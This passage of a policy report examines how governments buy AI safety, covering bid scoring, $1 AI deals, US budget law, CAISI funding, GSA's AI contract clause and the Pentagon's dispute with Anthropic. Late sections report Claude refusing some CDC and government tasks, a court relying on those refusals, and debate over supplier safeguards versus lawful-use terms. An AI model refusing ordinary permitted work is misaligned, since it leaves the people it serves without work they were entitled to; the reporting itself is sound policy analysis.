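A buyer could fix this by setting a minimum quality score. A minimum of 60 would exclude C, and B would win. The buyer could also score prices against a published budget instead of the lowest bid. If the budget is £20 million and a bid's price score is the percentage of the budget it would save, A scores 64 in total, B 70 and C 65, so B wins again.

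Counting the cost over several years may also help. If C charges £1 for the first year and £6 million for each of the next two, its three-year price is £12 million. If A's three-year price is £10 million and B's is £13 million, C's total score at 70/30 falls to 60.

Under EU law, a buyer can't reject a bid solely because its price is very low, or even zero. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that Slovenia's interior ministry had to treat an offer of free access to a legal database as abnormally low and ask the bidder, Tax-Fin-Lex, to explain it. In Britain, the Procurement Act lets a buyer disregard an abnormally low bid, but only after giving the supplier a chance to show that it can do the work at that price. An AI developer with plenty of money could probably show this easily, so a minimum quality score is a more reliable protection.

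US agencies have already received offers like C's. In August 2025, GSA announced partnerships through which agencies could use OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI tools for $1 each. These deals did not come from a scored contest, but they have a similar effect on the safety premium. Suppose an ordinary AI system costs an agency $8 million and an assured one costs $10 million, a premium of $2 million. If a $1 system that does the same job becomes available, the premium rises to almost $10 million, even though the assured system's cost and the losses it prevents haven't changed.

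GSA defended the deals as a way to modernise operations, improve decisions and get better results for taxpayers. Cheap access lets agencies find out what a tool is good for before they spend much on it. An agency that no longer pays for licences may also have more to spend on testing, if its budget rules let it move the money.

Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, argues that the low price hides other costs. Federal staff need training and have to correct the AI's mistakes on top of their usual work. Agencies may become dependent on two companies, and a breach at either could expose sensitive government data. She doesn't estimate these costs, and some would also arise with AI bought at full price. Her point about dependence is the most relevant to award rules because the low price is temporary; OpenAI offered its $1 price for a year. If an agency's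 staff have come to rely on a tool by the time such an offer ends, the agency has to accept the new price or pay to switch, and it has less bargaining power than it had at the start.

Before accepting a $1 offer, an agency could ask for a written limit on the price in later years and the right to take its data elsewhere. It could also require the supplier to allow independent tests. A developer willing to charge so little to win government customers may well agree to these terms. They will be harder to get once the agency depends on the product.

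### Whether the safety score reflects real safety

Bid B deserves its extra marks only if its supplier's claims are true and the evaluators can check them. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied what AI vendors tell American state and local governments about their products. They examined the FactSheet, a GovAI Coalition form with 23 open-ended questions. The coalition is a group of more than 600 public bodies. Two researchers scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale, using a published guide to transparency. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

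Vendors were much better at explaining what their products were for than how well they worked. Sixteen of the 39 forms got the top score for describing intended uses and limits, but 22 got the lowest score for training data. Twenty-one gave no performance results, though 18 of these mentioned a measure. One vendor claimed 90 per cent accuracy "based on internal testing". No vendor reported results on a public set of test questions, so buyers couldn't compare products.

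The interviews suggest why. Many vendors treated the form, which the coalition publishes, as a chance to advertise. Some feared that competitors would use public-records law to read their answers. Others had built their products on another company's model and didn't know how that company had trained it. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the forms are useful for starting a conversation but that governments shouldn't rely on them for technical evaluation, and recommend adding independent audits, trials and direct testing.

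The study measured how much vendors disclosed, not whether it was true, and most vendors had little to gain from giving more detail. A bidder for a £10 million contract with marks for test results would probably try harder, but it would also have more reason to exaggerate. In the 70/30 contest, B beats A by only 3.6 points. If 6 of B's 15 extra quality marks come from unfounded claims, A should have won.

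Evaluators can reduce this risk by giving marks only for evidence they can check, such as an outside tester's report or a system they can try themselves. They could also keep some test questions secret and put them to every shortlisted system. At 50 pence a question, running 3,000 questions on each of five systems would cost £7,500, far less than the £3 million difference between the bids.

### Rules that favour tested AI

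In a submission to OMB on earlier federal AI rules, the Future of Life Institute proposed that agencies define exactly where and how they will use an AI system, then favour bids that show success in minimising the risks of that use. Bidders would then know what to test for. The institute also wanted contracts to forbid and penalise use outside the defined area, so that an agency couldn't buy a system tested for answering benefits queries and then use it to decide claims.

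OMB's current memo on buying AI, M-25-22, tells agencies to test proposed systems before choosing one, where practicable. It also calls for contract terms that allow continued testing and monitoring and require suppliers to give notice before adding new AI features. But it doesn't specify how much weight to give safety when scoring bids. An agency could follow the memo, find that the more expensive bid is safer, and still choose the cheaper one because its own award criteria put price first.

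South Korea has gone further by writing a preference for verified, certified or assessed products into law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Article 30 requires public bodies that want to use such AI to give priority to products that have passed verification or certification. Article 35 requires the same priority for products whose effects on basic rights have been assessed.

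The law calls for public bodies to consider these products first but doesn't set the size of the preference. A buyer might use it only to break ties, and it would then hardly ever justify a premium. If the buyer instead gave certified products 5 extra marks out of 100, with a price weight of 30 per cent, a certified product could cost 20 per cent more than an identical uncertified one and still get the same score.

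The two articles also call for different kinds of evidence, since certification involves a check by another organisation, while companies can carry out the rights assessments themselves. A Korean official who gives both the same bonus could therefore pay as much for a company's assessment of its own product as for an outside check.

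## Budget rules that shape what can be bought and for how long

A safer bid can win on the published award criteria and still not lead to a contract because the agency's available funds cannot legally be used for it. US law limits every appropriation by purpose, time and amount. These limits apply to all purchases, but they cause particular trouble for safety work, which is often new to the budget and may need to change when the AI model changes.

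### Purpose, time and amount

An agency may spend an appropriation only on the purposes for which Congress provided it. Congress can't list every purchase, so GAO, which rules on these questions, allows an expense that contributes to the funded activity, unless a law forbids it or another appropriation already covers it. A benefits office can therefore pay for a monitor on its own chatbot. The office would struggle to justify paying for a study of whether the model behind the chatbot could help someone make a weapon, because that has little to do with paying benefits. A similar question about whose budget could pay for extra safety arose when the government bought cars with air bags.

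The time limit matters most for services. Operating money usually lasts for one fiscal year, from 1 October to 30 September. Under the bona fide needs rule, an agency can use it only for a genuine need of that year. An office with $300,000 left over in September can't spend it on monitoring for the year after next. Once the year ends, the agency has five more years to pay bills on contracts it has signed, but it can't use the money for new ones.

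An evaluation that ends in a single report counts as one job, because a partial report is of little use. The agency charges the whole cost to the budget for the year in which it signs the contract, even if the evaluator finishes the following year. Monitoring is useful day by day, so the agency normally charges each year's service to that year's budget. Congress has relaxed this rule by letting agencies sign contracts for up to 12 months of monitoring that span two fiscal years and charge the full cost to the first. A test before launch is still easier to fund than several years of monitoring afterward, regardless of which would reduce risk more.

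The Antideficiency Act limits the amount agencies can spend by barring officials from committing more money than Congress has provided, or committing it before Congress has provided it. Officials who break this rule can lose their jobs, and anyone who does so knowingly and wilfully can go to prison for up to two years. Agencies therefore avoid open-ended promises. A contract to pay for testing "every new model" has no upper limit if nobody knows how many models the supplier will release, so a careful official would set a maximum number of tests. Some software licences also require the customer to cover the supplier's legal losses without limit, which an agency can't agree to unless a law specifically allows it.

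### Research, procurement and operating money

The Defense Department also has to match each purchase to the right type of appropriation.

| Type of money | Typical use for a safety tool | Time to sign new contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Building and testing a new monitor | Two years |
| Procurement | Buying finished equipment or software | Usually three years |
| Operation and maintenance | Subscriptions, staff and routine upkeep | One year |

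These categories suit missiles better than software. A missile is designed, then produced, then used, but engineers may redesign a monitor every month while it is in use. If they retrain it because attackers have changed their methods, the work could count as upkeep or as development. An official who pays from the wrong account has to move the cost to the right one, and violates the Antideficiency Act if that account didn't have enough money. Civilian agencies usually divide their funds into fewer categories, though some keep separate accounts for technology projects.

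The divisions can leave a working tool without money for its use. The Air Force paid HiddenLayer to develop one, but a unit that wanted to use the result for years would have to request operating money long in advance. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows how early requests start at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. In June 2026, Congress was still working on NIST's request for fiscal 2027, and the agency was next due to prepare its request for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. If the leading AI model changed every seven weeks, Epoch AI's median, it would change about nine times between that June and the start of fiscal 2028.

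### Contracts that last longer than a year

When funding is yearly, agencies often sign a one-year contract with options to extend it. The agency can decline an option, so the supplier can't count on the later years.

Suppose a monitor for the benefits chatbot costs $900,000 to set up and $900,000 a year to run. Over three years it costs $3.6 million, or an average of $1.2 million a year. A supplier that is sure of only one year may charge $1.8 million for that year, to recover the set-up cost, and $900,000 for each of two option years. The total is the same if the agency uses both options, but the first-year price is 50 per cent higher than the three-year average, so an office that had reserved $1.2 million would have to refuse.

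A multi-year contract covers up to five years of needs. To use one, a civilian agency must find that its need is reasonably firm and will continue for the whole period, and that a longer contract would increase competition or save money. It must also set aside either the full price or the first year's price plus the expected cost of ending the contract early. In the example, the office would pay the supplier $1.2 million in the first year, but the supplier would still have $600,000 of set-up costs to recover. The office would therefore have to set aside $1.8 million, though it would spend the extra $600,000 only if it cancelled.

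When the Defense Department buys equipment this way, it must also expect significant savings, stable funding and a stable design. A monitor built for one language model would probably not meet the design requirement. For services, the department must show that it has a continuing need and that the supplier must make a large initial investment, for example in equipment or training a specialised workforce. Monitoring bought as a service has a better chance of meeting these requirements, particularly if the contract requires the supplier to detect misuse of whichever model the agency is using.

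Cancellation charges can protect a programme if they are large enough. *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports a White House warning that the Army and Navy could owe up to $4.4 billion if Tomahawk missile production isn't funded by June 2027, which gives Congress a strong reason to keep paying. A charge of $600,000 would offer much less protection because few people outside the benefits office would notice it.

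### Where a three-year monitoring contract stalls

Suppose the benefits office finds the $1.8 million and plans to sign, on 1 October 2026, the first day of fiscal 2027, a one-year contract with two options. Congress hasn't passed the office's full-year appropriation by then, but a continuing resolution that President Trump signed on 2 September extends existing funding until 11 December, a date given in International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits Still in Dispute*.

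A continuing resolution is a temporary law that keeps most funding at its existing level and excludes money for new programmes. An office that ran a chatbot last year can therefore keep running it, but may have to wait to buy a new tool to monitor it. The chatbot may run without that safeguard in the meantime.

The office's lawyers might be able to argue that the ban doesn't apply. It usually covers activities for which money wasn't available the year before. If the office's general operating account could have paid for a monitor last year, buying one now may be legal even though the office didn't buy one then. But the office still has only last year's level of funding, and last year's contracts have probably used most of it. The Defense Department would find this argument harder to make because its budget lists programmes in much more detail.

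Congress can also write exceptions, called anomalies, into a continuing resolution. In November 2026 the White House sent a 12-page list of requests, including $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence programme, more than $21 billion for submarines and $70 million for surveillance of biological threats and infectious disease. A $1.8 million monitor is unlikely to make such a list as a separate item.

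The White House asked for the next continuing resolution to last until 31 March 2027, according to the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). If Congress agrees and then passes a full-year appropriation, the benefits office must still wait for OMB to release the money and for its own managers to divide it up. If the office signs on 1 June 2027, eight months late, the 12-month rule lets it use fiscal 2027 money to cover the service until 31 May 2028. If negotiations run past 30 September, that money expires and the office must pay the first-year price from its 2028 budget.

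Renewal is easier because a monitor that is already running counts as existing work under a later continuing resolution, which helps keep it going. The office uses fiscal 2028 money for the first option, which begins in June 2028.

In December 2028, halfway through the three years, the developer retires the model behind the chatbot. The monitor starts missing attacks on the new model, and adapting it will cost $400,000. If the contract already includes this kind of change, the office can generally charge it to the fiscal 2028 money that paid for the option. That money expired in September, but it can still cover adjustments to an existing contract if any is left. If the contract covers only the old model, the work is a new need, so the office must use fiscal 2029 money and may have to hold another competition. It could also be under another continuing resolution at the time.

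The office can avoid much of this delay by including a set number of model changes in the original price, although that raises the first bill.

A funding gap can make a monitoring tool less useful even if the agency has already paid for it. If appropriations lapse, the supplier can keep working with money the agency has already committed, but many of the staff who read the tool's warnings may have to stay at home. The shutdown in late 2025 lasted 43 days, according to NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown*. An agency could plan for someone to stay on duty, but without an appropriation the law allows this only in limited cases, such as an imminent threat to life or property.

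### Why agencies can't simply accept free help

The Antideficiency Act also restricts when an office in this position can accept a free monitor, or a free test from a non-profit. It bars officials from accepting "voluntary services" except in emergencies that threaten human life or property, or where another law allows it. Without this rule, people could work for an agency unpaid and later demand money from Congress. The agency could also use outside help to run a bigger programme than Congress had agreed to fund.

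GAO and the Justice Department say the ban on voluntary services doesn't cover "gratuitous" ones, where the helper agrees in writing beforehand not to seek payment. An evaluator such as METR could therefore test an agency's system for free if it signed such an agreement. GAO applied similar reasoning in 2004, when it allowed GSA to hire property brokers under no-cost contracts because the brokers had no right to payment from GSA. The ban also has an exception for emergencies, which would let an agency under attack accept help from a security firm but wouldn't cover a year of routine monitoring.

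An agency generally needs a law that lets it keep donated money or goods. Without one, it has to pass donated money to the Treasury. The Commerce Department has such a law for gifts of property. Federal laboratories can also sign cooperative research agreements under which a partner supplies staff, services or equipment. NIST used these agreements for the consortium of companies, universities and other groups that it formed around the AI Safety Institute in 2024. CAISI therefore has more ways to accept free help than a benefits office does.

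Free help has a budget drawback even when it is legal. A continuing resolution carries forward what an agency spent before, so if a donor provides a monitor for free one year and charges $900,000 for it the next, the agency has no earlier spending on it to carry forward. The $1 deals for AI systems have the same drawback. An agency that hasn't asked for more money by the time the offer ends may have to take it from other work, and optional safety tests are easy to cut.

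### Partial remedies

Congress can remove the time limit by making money available "until expended", which officials call no-year money. It usually does this for NIST's main research account, which pays for CAISI, so CAISI can sign new contracts with money left over from earlier years. Congress has also set long time limits, such as ten years for the fund behind BioShield, a programme that bought biodefence drugs. Neither approach increases the amount, and Congress can take back unspent money.

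Shared funds help an agency that discovers a need between budgets. The Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created in 2017 and GSA runs, pays for technology projects that agencies propose to a central board. At first agencies had to repay the full amount, which suited projects that would save money. A safety tool mostly prevents losses that were never budgeted for, so it may not free up any money for repayment. After Congress added $1 billion in 2021, the board could accept partial or minimal repayment, and it put much of the new money into cybersecurity.

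Neither the fund's money nor its authority to make new investments is guaranteed. Congress took back $100 million in 2024, and the original investment authority expired in December 2025. An agency needs to confirm that Congress has renewed that authority before planning a purchase around the fund. The fund pays for projects, so successful applicants still have to find money for operating costs afterwards.

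In fiscal 2021 Congress began an experiment that let eight defence software programmes pay for development, purchase and operation from one budget line. One of them was Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse images from drones and other sources. A team with such funding can retrain a monitor without first deciding whether the work is upkeep or development. Appropriators were slow to expand the experiment because they wanted evidence that it improved results. One of the eight programmes, a system for background checks on government staff, ran years late, so flexible funding doesn't make up for poor management. Even so, in 2024 a commission that Congress had set up to review defence budgeting recommended letting programmes use development, purchase or operation money for software throughout its life.

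### What CAISI has to spend

CAISI can spend only what Congress appropriates, but the figures quoted for its budget may also be sums the president has requested or Congress has authorised. An authorisation gives a programme a legal basis and often states how much Congress may provide.

| Stage | Amount a year | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriated for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Continuing resolution carries on existing funding |
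| Requested for fiscal 2027 | $27 million or $28 million | Congress hasn't decided |
| House Science Committee bill, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million | Not law |
| Wider AI bill, 2027 to 2029 | $100 million | Not law |

The statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 appropriations law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, directs at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to $10,000,000" of NIST's AI money to CAISI. The CAISI figure is a ceiling, so NIST could give it less. In April, the advocacy group ARI (2026) published a letter in which House members asked appropriators to fully fund NIST's AI work in fiscal 2027.

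The Trump administration made the higher request for 2027. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, lists a $16.053 million increase that would raise CAISI's budget to $27 million. About $11 million of the increase would go to evaluating American and foreign AI systems, and $5 million to research and published evaluations of leading models. The request would also fund 34 new staff posts in NIST's AI work. Gates and Szakal put CAISI's budget at $28 million, apparently because they count the whole $17 million increase in NIST's AI funding, which includes $947,000 of general adjustments.

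The administration wants to expand CAISI while cutting the laboratory programmes of NIST, its parent agency, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The request cuts $19 million from biotechnology and biomanufacturing standards, slightly more than it adds for AI. If CAISI relies on NIST's biologists for advice on biological threats, that cut could offset some of its gain. The House version provides $725.4 million for the laboratories, but that total doesn't determine CAISI's share.

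The authorisation bills are further from producing money. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). By mid-September the committee's AI bills still hadn't reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor*, 2026). In late November the $100 million figure reappeared in a draft AI law that Republicans hoped to pass before the new Congress met in January, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Even if the draft became law, Congress would normally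 still need to appropriate the money for CAISI.

None of the 12 appropriations bills for fiscal 2027 had become law by 30 November. The House had passed three and the Senate none. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate Appropriations Committee, expected another continuing resolution until February or March. The previous year's appropriations weren't complete until the end of January, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*.

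OMB usually releases money under a continuing resolution in proportion to the number of days the resolution covers. On a $10 million budget, CAISI would get about $2 million for the 72 days to 11 December, and about $5 million for the half-year to 31 March. It could add any money left from earlier years. It would be unwise to hire 34 people based only on a budget request, because CAISI would still have to pay their salaries if Congress left the budget at $10 million. Each month of delay also leaves less time to recruit before the fiscal year ends.

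### Longer budgets in Britain and the EU

UK AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. The story uses a new name for CAISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. UK AISI's outside contracts described earlier total about £8 million over more than two years, so it probably spends most of its budget on other things, such as its own staff and computing.

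British departments also know their likely budgets further ahead than American agencies usually do. The 2025 Spending Review set day-to-day budgets up to 2028-29 and capital budgets up to 2029-30. DSIT, UK AISI's parent department, has a budget of £58.5 billion over the four years from 2026-27, according to UKRI, the main public funder of British research. UKRI gets £38.6 billion of this and has published yearly plans. One of its AI funding lines rises from £143 million in 2026-27 to £397 million in 2029-30.

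These plans don't guarantee funding. Parliament still votes the money each year, ministers can change budgets at the next review, and UKRI describes its figures as a guide. But Parliament also votes an advance for the first months of each year, so departments seldom face the kind of funding gap that can close US government offices.

In Britain, the split between day-to-day and capital spending causes a milder version of the Defense Department's problem. The government counts research and development as capital, so a department could pay for developing a new evaluation from its capital budget, while a subscription to a monitoring tool would normally be day-to-day spending. Departments generally can't move capital money into day-to-day budgets without the Treasury's agreement, so a department could have enough money to develop a safety tool but not to run it.

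The EU sets spending limits for seven years at a time, and its current plan covers 2021 to 2027. The AI Office's tender draws on Digital Europe, a programme within that plan. The EU's annual budget separates commitments, the total it may promise, from payments, the cash it may pay out that year. The Commission can therefore commit the full value of a three-year contract at the start and pay as the work arrives. Technopolis's contract under the tender runs until the end of 2028, a year after the current plan ends.

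If the EU doesn't adopt its annual budget on time, it can generally spend up to one-twelfth of the previous year's amount each month. This resembles a US continuing resolution, but an EU contract whose funds are already committed is less exposed to the delay than a US contract option that the agency must fund again every year.

A seven-year plan is slow to change. The EU designed Digital Europe before ChatGPT existed, and the AI Office had to fit its tender into that programme. The Commission has proposed folding Digital Europe into a larger European Competitiveness Fund from 2028. AI evaluations would then compete for money with much other technology and industrial spending, and a follow-on to the current tender would depend on how much of the new fund goes to safety work.

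## Political limits on buying safety

An agency with suitable award criteria and enough money may still stop buying safety, because politicians decide which risks the government pays to reduce, and they get little credit for preventing failures. In the United States, a president can also change what agencies ask AI suppliers to prove, without waiting for Congress.

### Why prevention is easy to cut

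Suppose the benefits office's chatbot has a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure each year, and a monitor costing $1 million a year halves that chance. Over a four-year presidential term, the chance of avoiding a serious failure is about 92 per cent without the monitor and 96 per cent with it. So in about 92 terms out of 100, the office spends $4 million on the monitor but would have avoided a failure without it. In about 4, the monitor prevents a failure, but nobody can see that it did. In the other 4, the chatbot fails despite the monitor, and critics can call the money wasted.

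A politician who cancels the monitor can announce the saving at once and will probably leave office before anything goes wrong. Voters may encourage this. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US election results with disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, although the study estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage. AI failures are much less familiar to voters than floods, so preventing them may win even fewer votes.

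A new government can also keep spending but change what it buys. One administration may call a model safe if it won't help anyone make a weapon, while the next may care more about whether its answers favour a political party. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety.

Suppliers have to allow for changes in the definition of safety when they set their prices. A supplier that spends $1.5 million on evidence for one definition needs to recover $375,000 a year if it expects that definition to last four years, or $750,000 a year if it expects a change after two. The shorter period raises the safety premium, although the work is the same.

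### From "unbiased AI" to a contract clause

Trump set out his own requirements in July 2025 in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It introduced two principles for language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means putting factual accuracy first and admitting uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means not slanting answers towards an ideology. The order also required agencies to make suppliers pay the cost of decommissioning a model if an agency ended a contract because the supplier had broken the principles.

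OMB turned the order into purchasing instructions in memo M-26-04 on 11 December 2025. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, agencies had to put the principles into contracts for language models, consider doing the same for other AI models, and update their procedures by 11 March 2026. They also had to give users a way to report answers that broke the principles.

Truth-seeking overlaps with ordinary safety, because a chatbot that flags uncertainty about whether someone qualifies for a benefit is safer than one that guesses. Neutrality is harder to test than truth-seeking, since two careful evaluators can disagree about whether an answer takes sides.

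GSA's first draft of a contract clause went well beyond these principles. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contracting officers were to include the clause in all contracts for AI capabilities. MeriTalk reported in March that suppliers would have had to let agencies use their systems for "any lawful government purpose". The draft also barred AI systems from refusing tasks because of the supplier's own policies.

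The government had a reasonable case for such terms. An agency that builds its work around a model needs to know which tasks the model will do, and officials, unlike a company's policy staff, answer to voters. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran into this problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some of its prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work.

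Civil-liberties groups thought the draft would make AI less safe. EFF, a digital-rights group, accepted that governments can use purchasing to pursue policy goals. But it argued in comments filed with three other organisations that companies would have to switch off any safeguard that blocked a government request. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology added that the terms could scare responsible companies away from government work. The CDC case supports part of their argument. A CDC scientist may need answers about a dangerous virus that staff in a benefits office will never need, and Anthropic solved the problem for the CDC without removing the limits for everyone.

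Industry worried more about cost. The Foundation for American Innovation's *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* supported the aims of secure purchasing and data protection but warned that the draft would reduce the number of suppliers, slow updates and raise prices by forcing companies to build separate versions for the government. The foundation suggested a short list of compulsory terms that agencies could add to for particular orders.

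GSA withdrew the "any lawful" licence in its June draft. It also capped decommissioning costs and gave suppliers written notice and a chance to fix a problem before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). But the draft extended duties to the whole supply chain, including developers with no part in the main contract, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026).

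PSC, an association of government contractors, called these duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download (PSC 2026). Such a developer may not know that a contractor is using its model and has little reason to sign anything. Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's head of external affairs, argued that duties should depend on who handles the government's data, not on who developed the model.

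GSA largely accepted his point in the final clause, issued on 28 September 2026. Subcontractors now have duties under the clause only if they handle government data. GSA met PSC's objection only in part. It exempted fully open models from its requirements on foreign control, but not models whose developers publish only the weights.

| Subject | First draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
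| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | Narrower licence | Licence to use the model |
| Political content | Model must be neutral and nonpartisan | No built-in partisan or ideological judgements | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension by the government | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | Supplier may have to pay | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

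The civil-liberties groups' two main complaints were about the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals. The licence was withdrawn, and neither Will nor Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists a ban on refusals among the final terms.

### What the final clause requires

The clause applies to GSA purchases in which a language model is an important part of the product and handles government data. It doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

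Suppliers must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective when users ask for facts, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty when information is incomplete or contradictory. Since the supplier only has to make reasonable efforts, one wrong answer about a benefit probably wouldn't break the contract. A supplier that had never tested the model's accuracy would find it much harder to show that it had made those efforts.

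The clause lets the government run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and any other factor it chooses, but provides no money for testing. An agency could use these tests to check a supplier's safety claims. Under the same contract, one administration could also test whether a model helps people make weapons, and the next could test whether it refuses too often.

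An agency can suspend its use of the model at any time. That lets officials act quickly when they find a danger, but suppliers can't predict what might prompt a suspension.

The notice rules in GSA's clause give agencies more time to test. A supplier must give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a language model. It has seven days to report a change that materially weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes the model perform worse. Under FedRAMP's rules, an agency might not hear about a new model until two weeks after it arrives, whereas GSA's clause gives the benefits office a month beforehand to run its questions. The requirement to report weaker guardrails also implies that the government may want to keep a supplier's limits, which the first draft treated mainly as an obstacle.

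The 25 per cent cap applies to decommissioning costs after the government ends a contract for cause. On a $4 million order, the supplier would owe at most $1 million of those costs. Without a cap, a small company that builds products on someone else's model could owe more than it earned from the contract.

A safer bid earns no extra marks under these terms, so an agency that wants to reward safety still has to put it in the award criteria. The clause may not last, because it departs from GSA's normal regulation and GSA can rescind it or replace it through formal rulemaking.

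Defense Department guidance issued in October 2026 keeps the language of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality that GSA had mostly dropped. MeriTalk reports that contractors must respond within 15 business days to a written notice that a model's answers appear to break these principles. Officials can adapt the contract terms to the complexity and risk of each purchase, and may ask for information about training, evaluations and safeguards, which could help them judge a supplier's safety claims. But a company that sells the same model to GSA and the Defense Department may now need two sets of paperwork.

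### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them through the software or see directly how the Defense Department used the model. With the limits in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

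That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law hadn't caught up with what AI made possible. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms in all the department's AI contracts.

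Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February and gave them three days to accept. He said that if they refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate government systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. This second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which conflicted with labelling it a danger.

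Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving some up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company, even if it was unrelated. He formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two separate laws. The next day, a senior official at the department emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract terms.

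Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes | No |
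| Main reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Failed contract negotiations |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. Government lawyers had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access models already running on defence systems. The judge also noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before deploying it. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was expected to appeal.

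The D.C. Circuit majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could, in theory, supply changed versions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges also relied on evidence that Claude had refused tasks for the government, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. The department feared that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge thought that this law also required malicious intent.

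The designation under the second law therefore still stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*).

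The Pentagon's supporters object to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that this creates uncertainty during operations, though he accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business. A commander has good reason to want to know a tool's limits in advance. But the department could have met that need by changing suppliers, and Anthropic had offered to help with the move. The harder legal question is when a supplier that refuses a contract term also becomes a security risk.

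### What keeping a safeguard can cost a supplier

A supplier that refuses to remove a safeguard risks losing more than the contract in dispute. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, but the company feared that the full set of bans would cost it "multiple billions" in 2026 revenue. It expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers. These are the company's own estimates, and the California court blocked the bans within a month, so the actual loss was probably smaller.

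The evidence that Anthropic's relations with customers suffered is firmer. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about the consequences of working with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a non-defence contract for the Food and Drug Administration.

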